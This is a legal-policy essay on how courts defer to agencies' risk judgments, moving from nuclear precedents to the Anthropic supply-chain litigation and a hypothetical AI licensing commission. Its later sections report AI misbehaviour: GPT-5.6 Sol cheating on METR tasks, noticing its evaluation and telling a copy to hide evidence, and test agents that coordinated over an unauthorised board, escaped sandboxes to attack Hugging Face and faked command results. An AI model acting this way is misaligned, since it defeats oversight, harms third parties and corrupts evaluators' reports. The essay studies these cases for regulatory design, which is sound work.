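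Under these laws, the developer makes the main judgment about a model's danger. Courts have no reason to defer to that judgment as they do to the NRC's. Judges defer to an agency because a legislature gave it the decision, and no legislature has authorised a company to decide how much danger the public must accept. The company also profits from releasing the model. Its safety report is evidence that the other side can challenge with its own experts. A company can also be held liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, though most other owners did not supply them. An outside auditor's opinion, which Illinois has also made part of its law on frontier developers, would be better evidence than a company's own report, but courts would have no more reason to defer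 to it.

But if a regulator adopts the company's assessment as its own finding, a court might defer to it. The court should first ask how much of the assessment the regulator checked, because a company's safety data can be false, as the leak tests at Three Mile Island were.

### One designation under two statutes

The fullest judicial review so far of an official's judgment about an AI system's danger arose from a contract dispute. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the NRC was among those that complied. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered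 the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the 2010 statute, the older of the two. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

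The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon was making predictions within its "special expertise", so Lin's review had to be "most deferential". These are almost O'Connor's words in *Baltimore Gas*, but the lawyers left out her condition that the prediction be at the frontiers of science. Lin replied that "even according maximum deference" she could find no basis for suspecting covert sabotage.

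She had little analysis to defer to. The only justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the record contained no explanation of how it could do this, and the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model after delivering it. Anthropic could change a model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its contractors would test first. The government then argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" new version. But it also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was that it did not trust the company.

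Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Judges normally accept an agency's published reasons as its real ones, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court rejected a reason that seemed contrived. Just Security contrasts that case with *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Court deferred heavily to the president on national security, and notes that the two conflict when an agency invokes national security. Lin followed *Department of Commerce* and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

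The judge cancelled the designation. In reactor licence cases, courts have often left the licence in force while sending it back to the regulator. The Pentagon had already been under a preliminary injunction for more than five months and could not show any harm from it.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That worry is reasonable, but it supports choosing another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, more than it suggests that this one would commit sabotage.

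### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law, two to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" a model without a bad motive, and that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

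On this reading of the statute, the facts were easy to settle because Anthropic agreed that it trains restrictions into its models. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception, to match the surrounding words. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

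The majority did defer on other points. The statute allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over checking each system that used Claude. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. In both decisions, the reasons for deferring concerned the military's authority on national security and didn't depend on whether the Pentagon understands AI models better than a judge does.

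The majority came closer to O'Connor's reasoning at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Judge Rao suggested the unpredictability of AI tools, together with distrust of the supplier, could justify the designation. Unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, since the government had conceded in California that other models are unpredictable too. The restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude are a better reason for the exclusion.

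The two courts also disagreed about what caused the designation. The D.C. Circuit thought it was the failed negotiation. It saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements, because the Pentagon had done business with the company through years of similar advocacy. This is plausible, but Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk.

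Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the majority for holding some of Claude's refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since fixed them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

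We can learn little from either ruling about how judges would treat a scientific finding that a model is dangerous. The Pentagon feared that Claude would do too little. It had not found through testing that Claude might help somebody build a weapon or might escape human control. The main disputes were over the meaning of two statutes and the motives of the people involved. The technical claim about safety came from Anthropic, which said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Neither court deferred to that claim or had to decide whether it was true.

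### Older statutes after *Loper Bright*

Since *Loper Bright*, an agency that wants to regulate AI under an older law can no longer win just by offering a permissible reading of it. In the Anthropic litigation, the judges' own readings mattered more than how much they trusted the Pentagon. Under Lin's narrow reading, the Pentagon could not support its finding, while under Katsas's broad reading, it had almost nothing to prove. *Loper Bright* therefore doesn't always hurt agencies. Congress often writes security laws broadly, and a judge who follows the wording may give an agency more power over AI than legislators intended.

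The Defense Production Act of 1950 could raise the same problem. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. A court would have to decide whether a law about wartime supplies allows either use. If an agency claimed that such a law let it license every frontier model, it would probably also face the major questions doctrine, as the NRC did in the Texas waste case.

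Some older laws prevent almost all court review. *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from that section. If Commerce used this law against Anthropic's models in June, the company could have argued little except that the controls were unconstitutional or plainly exceeded the department's powers. The 2010 supply-chain law also bars court review in some cases where the government limits what it discloses, though Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. The government had put its whole record on the public docket anyway.

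Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by expressly giving the decision to an agency. It could, for example, forbid the release of a model above a certain size until the agency finds "reasonable assurance" that the model won't cause catastrophic harm, and let the agency define that harm. Judges would then decide how far the agency's power extends and whether the agency had used it rationally, as they do when the NRC defines a "substantial safety hazard". Such broad wording would probably survive a claim that Congress had given away its own power, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about telephone subsidies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

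The statute should also say what the agency may assume when evidence is missing. The lobster case shows that a court may otherwise make the agency ignore any harm it can't show is likely, and there may be little evidence about a new model before its release. If Congress wants the agency to follow an outside scientific body, it should say how closely, because the EPA lost the Yucca Mountain case by departing from the National Academy of Sciences' recommendations. Congress would also have to decide who can go to court. If it copied the Atomic Energy Act, people who thought a model too dangerous to release would first have to persuade the agency to admit them to its proceedings.

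## Whether the nuclear reasons for deference apply to AI

If Congress created an agency to license AI models, judges would have to decide how far to trust its findings about their dangers. Few scholars have addressed that question directly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a law that would require companies to get official approval before releasing a model. They expect judges to apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to every licensing standard, so the agency would have to support each one with evidence and apply it consistently. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, writes about agencies that use AI in their own decisions. He proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested its AI system, documented the results and obtained an independent check.

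Neither work addresses whether the reasons courts gave for trusting the NRC also apply to predictions about AI risk. Any answer is therefore an inference from the nuclear cases, not settled law or a conclusion of either work.

### Expertise

O'Connor gave the Commission's special expertise as a reason for deference in *Baltimore Gas*. Fitzhenry and Canaparo cite a paper by Paul Ray that splits this reason into four conditions. The agency must have expertise in the subject, a good decision must require that expertise, the agency must have used it, and the judges must be unable to acquire it with reasonable effort.

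An AI agency could plausibly meet these conditions, because it would only have to know more than a judge. It could hire people who test models every day, as the NRC employs people who inspect reactors. According to Caputo, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already has some of the necessary skills. He also notes that Justice Stevens reportedly said, while the Supreme Court was deciding *Chevron*, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who doesn't understand neural networks might reasonably defer to an AI agency for the same reason.

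But even the specialists have trouble measuring what the newest models can do. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it got 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the tests provide little evidence about longer work.

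METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but the experts who reached it lacked a good measurement. The NRC's staff could not verify their forecasts about buried waste either, though they could at least study rock and count past earthquakes.

Experts also disagree about how serious the danger is. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that many developers and scientists believe superhuman AI is imminent, but described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for now. An agency that must choose between such views is partly deciding how much risk to accept.

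Ray's last condition is also unlikely to hold for AI. The largest uncertainty in METR's result comes from how to count cheating, which changes the estimate about 24-fold. A judge can understand that choice, and ask the agency to defend it, without training in machine learning.

### Delegation by Congress

Courts deferred to the NRC because Congress had given it the decision, and Congress could do the same for an AI agency. JD Supra's *The Loper Decision & Future of AI Regulation* argues that *Loper Bright* does little to prevent this if Congress is explicit about the powers it grants. The New Lines Institute (2024) wanted Congress to restore part of *Chevron* by statute.

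Without such a law, an agency can't claim this kind of deference for a general licensing system. Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act, for instance, would be a poor basis for licensing because it exists to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. Courts may instead face AI risks in negligence suits, where they ask whether a developer acted reasonably. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards can already influence that judgment.

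Even a new statute might not give an AI regulator every advantage the NRC had in court. In *Vermont Yankee*, Rehnquist relied on Congress's decision to try nuclear energy. Elliott suggests that O'Connor could also have relied on that decision in *Baltimore Gas*, by finding an implied exemption from NEPA instead of announcing a rule for all frontier science. A law requiring an agency to keep dangerous models off the market would give judges no similar reason to favour their release.

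### A full public record

The NRC published its reasons for the zero-release assumption, and its opponents could read the evidence behind them. With AI, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the model, its training data and the logs of what it did.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also needed OpenAI's approval. If an agency based a licence on such an evaluation, a court could not tell from the report alone what the developer might have kept out.

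Congress could solve much of this problem by letting the agency demand the evidence. Courts already know how to handle trade secrets, and Caputo proposes that judges and, where appropriate, the challengers' experts see confidential material under a protective order. The EU has started with incident reports, which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes as a way to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know.

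An AI record could be better than the NRC's in one respect, because a challenger's expert with access to a model could repeat the agency's test and report a different result. In the NRC's case, there was no 250,000-year test of a salt bed to repeat.

A model may behave differently during a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told METR about the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and reported such behaviour. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that a test before release can't settle this and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Even a complete record of the tests might therefore not give judges the evidence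 they need.

### Limited purpose and offsetting caution

O'Connor accepted the zero-release assumption partly because the NRC used it only for individual reactor licences, and partly because the table overstated other harms. An AI agency could build a similar defence by setting security standards for all developers in one rule and assuming in each licence decision that those standards work. It could also overstate other dangers, for example by assuming that every criminal who asks a model for help gets it.

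The limited-purpose argument is weaker for AI. Waste was a side issue in deciding whether a particular reactor was safe to run, and the reactors would send similar waste to a common repository. The risk of people losing control of an AI model, by contrast, depends on that model's abilities and behaviour, and would be one of the main reasons for requiring a licence.

Overstating one risk is also less likely to make up for omitting another when the omitted harm is very large. Suppose an agency overstates the harm from AI misuse by 100 deaths a year and treats the chance of losing control of AI as zero. If a loss of control would kill a million people, the overstatement makes up for the omission only if the yearly chance is at most 1 in 10,000. If it would kill eight billion, the chance must be at most 1 in 80 million. No current test can show that a risk is that small. The people the agency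 protects from misuse also may not be the ones it exposes to a loss of control.

### Correcting mistakes later

In the Fermi case, Brennan let the AEC postpone its final safety finding because the agency would review the reactor again before it ran. AI regulators might get more chances to revisit a decision than the AEC did. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers much faster than anyone can dismantle a reactor, and small AI failures are common enough to learn from. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, or at least review the companies' investigations.

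A court can correct a mistaken licence by cancelling it only while someone can still withdraw the model. Mark and Scher point out that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are software that people can copy and distribute at will. Once a developer has published the weights, cancelling the licence doesn't recall the copies. A loss of control over an AI system would also mean that people could no longer correct their mistakes.

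Litigation is also slow compared with AI development. Elliott counts 14 years from the Midland reactor application in January 1969 to the Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas*. METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete half the time. Its best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, was 2 hours 42 minutes. Even its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, about seven months later, was four times as long, although both figures have wide margins. A developer might replace a model twice before a court sent the model's licence back to the agency.

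Rulemaking takes time too. By Mark and Scher's account, the White House may take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public may need up to 180 days to comment on a complex one, and the final White House review may take another 90. The steps they list for getting permission to collect information from companies add 268 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from many of these requirements. That would let the agency correct mistakes sooner, but judges would have less reason to trust it because it would have fewer public comments and a thinner record.

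### Which side deference helps

Deference to an agency helps whoever agrees with the agency. In most of the reactor cases it helped the industry, but Elliott cites a 2009 decision that relied on *Baltimore Gas* to uphold the denial of a water permit to a natural gas company. Deference would help an AI agency defeat a developer's legal challenge if it refused a licence because it assumed the worst about a model, or a challenge from the public if it granted the licence because it assumed the best. The same agency might take both positions under successive presidents, and a court could uphold each if the agency explained the change.

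Weakening deference would probably help developers more than the public. A developer refused a licence can nearly always go to court. People who fear its AI model might never reach court, because an agency like the NRC could refuse to admit them to its proceedings.

Developers also have a constitutional argument that reactor owners lacked. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms, though not its weights. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge agreed with an academic that his encryption program was speech, which put the licensing of such programs in doubt. Courts have more often upheld limits on what software does. In 2008 a judge refused to throw out an indictment for illegally exporting reactor simulation software, although the engineer argued that "code is speech". If a court treated a licensing rule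 as a restriction on speech, it would examine the agency's reasons more closely, and Adler's argument against extra deference in constitutional cases would apply. A challenger who thought the agency too lenient could not use that argument.

### A rule that puts the risk of losing control at zero

Suppose Congress sets up a commission that may license an AI model only with "reasonable assurance" that the model won't cause catastrophic harm. The commission adopts a rule that lists standard figures for different dangers. It sets the chance that a model will act in ways its operators can't stop at zero, because developers run their models in sealed computing environments and monitor them. Licensing boards must accept that figure. A citizens' group that the commission has admitted to its proceedings asks a court to strike down the rule.

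Under *Vermont Yankee*, the group could not force the commission to let it cross-examine the developers' engineers. The rule would survive a procedural challenge if the commission had given notice, considered comments and disclosed the studies it relied on. It would be vulnerable if the main evidence were a developer's secret test of its own security, since outsiders could not have commented on it. The commission might try to skip public comment by claiming an emergency. Mark and Scher note that the D.C. Circuit allowed aviation officials to do this for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons.

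The commission would have its best chance under *Baltimore Gas*. A court might well uphold the zero if the commission called it a working assumption, explained how the sealed environments could fail, and found each kind of failure too unlikely to affect any licence. The commission's case would be stronger if a separate rule already governed security and the group, like the NRDC in 1983, did not dispute that a failure was unlikely.

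After July 2026, a competent group would dispute it. That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what happened, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. One of the agents had set up the board through an internal store of software files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

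Hundreds of agents were able to get around their sandboxes in the same week because the file store gave them a way to communicate. That would have been almost impossible if the sandboxes had been independent barriers. Judge Bork assumed the same kind of independence when he multiplied the chances of an earthquake and a reactor accident at Diablo Canyon. A commission that relied on separate sandboxes would have to show that nothing connected them.

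The incident does not show how likely a catastrophe is. The commission could argue that developers keep released models under tighter control, since the main model involved was internal and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. It would need its own evidence for that, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. If the commission ignored the incident, it would probably lose under *State Farm* for failing to consider an important part of the problem. The commission would also have to justify using one figure for every model. The Third Circuit rejected a general answer in the Limerick case because accident risks differed between sites. Models differ too, as METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

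If the group complained that fear of AI was making people ill, the 1983 Three Mile Island ruling would probably defeat the claim, assuming the court read the new statute as it had read NEPA. The ruling would not stop the group from raising the harm that an actual loss of control would cause.

The 1985 case would matter if the incident came to light after the commission had closed its record. The Third Circuit let the NRC refuse a hearing on the falsified leak tests because nearly everyone involved had left. The commission could similarly say that the developer had retired the model and closed the connection between the sandboxes. A court following the 1985 majority might accept this if the commission had confirmed both facts itself. It should not accept the developer's word alone, or even its logs without an independent check. Operators falsified the readings at Unit 2, whereas the agents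 themselves did some of the falsifying in July 2026. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained deliberately false results from computer commands. The investigators found the examples they saw easy to spot, and they did not see agents successfully alter the original source of the transcripts.

*New York v. NRC* is the most serious obstacle for the commission. Under that decision, an agency can leave out a harm only if the harm is "remote and speculative", and the agency must weigh the consequences as well as the probability. The commission could quote the California committee, which used almost the same words about frontier models. But the committee added that the consequences might be "catastrophic or even existential", which the zero leaves out. The commission would also have to explain whether earlier escapes did little harm because its safeguards worked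 or because of what Judge Sentelle called "sheer luck".

The agency could probably fix the rule as the NRC did in 2014, by describing what would happen if control failed, whether anyone could shut the model down, and why it thought such a failure unlikely. It would not need a precise probability. On what is publicly known in October 2026, a court would probably reject an unexplained estimate of zero, while a low estimate supported by that kind of analysis would have a fair chance of being upheld. *Seven County* might not change the result for the estimate of zero, because the licence in this example depends on a finding of safety and not just on an environmental study.

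### Proposed remedies

One proposal is for courts to appoint their own experts. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets trial judges do so, but judges reviewing an agency's decision normally consider only the agency's record. An expert could explain what a test measured but should not add evidence or recommend an answer. The New Lines Institute would instead encourage judges to learn the basics of AI, which would help with a choice like METR's about how to count cheating.

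It would also be hard to find experts who don't depend on the developers for access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI but worked on its premises and within a scope it had agreed to. Elliott instead proposes that outside scientists review the agency's work before it decides, and that judges check whether the agency answered the scientists' criticisms. That seems better, because the agency can still correct its mistakes and both sides can see the advice.

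A second remedy would require an agency to disclose disagreement among its own scientists. Elliott points out that the public record already shows the changes White House economists make to EPA rules, and that this disclosure has done no obvious harm. The waste cases also offer some support, since Commissioner Gilinsky's published doubts about the repository date proved more accurate than his colleagues' forecast. Disclosure would also help a court see whether a finding came from the staff or from commissioners whom the president can dismiss.

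The earlier objection, that scientists will write less frankly if judges may read their notes, still applies. A short statement of the main disagreements, with the agency's answers, would discourage frankness less than releasing every draft. For AI, the rule would also have to cover the developer's safety staff, because they may know more about the model than anyone at the agency. Judges should not treat a single dissent as proof of error, since someone will nearly always disagree on a subject this uncertain.

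The third remedy is an expiry date, which the International Center for Law & Economics wants future AI regulations to include, along with periodic review. Developers no longer have to meet a safety requirement once it lapses, but if a finding that models are safe lapses, licensing stops until the agency renews the finding. Fixed dates also don't guarantee fresh thinking. The NRC reviewed its waste findings in 1999 and left them unchanged. If renewal requires a full, year-long rulemaking, a finding that lasts six months will lapse before the agency can renew it, stopping licensing even when nothing is wrong.

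It may be better to tie expiry to events. Caputo proposes that an agency give notice and update its documents whenever a change to its own AI system significantly alters the results. The same rule could apply to safety findings about developers' models, though developers and the agency would argue over which changes were significant. Those arguments would be easier to settle if agencies recorded their scientific premises, as Elliott advises. For example, if a commission had written in its finding that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate, the finding would have expired in July 2026.
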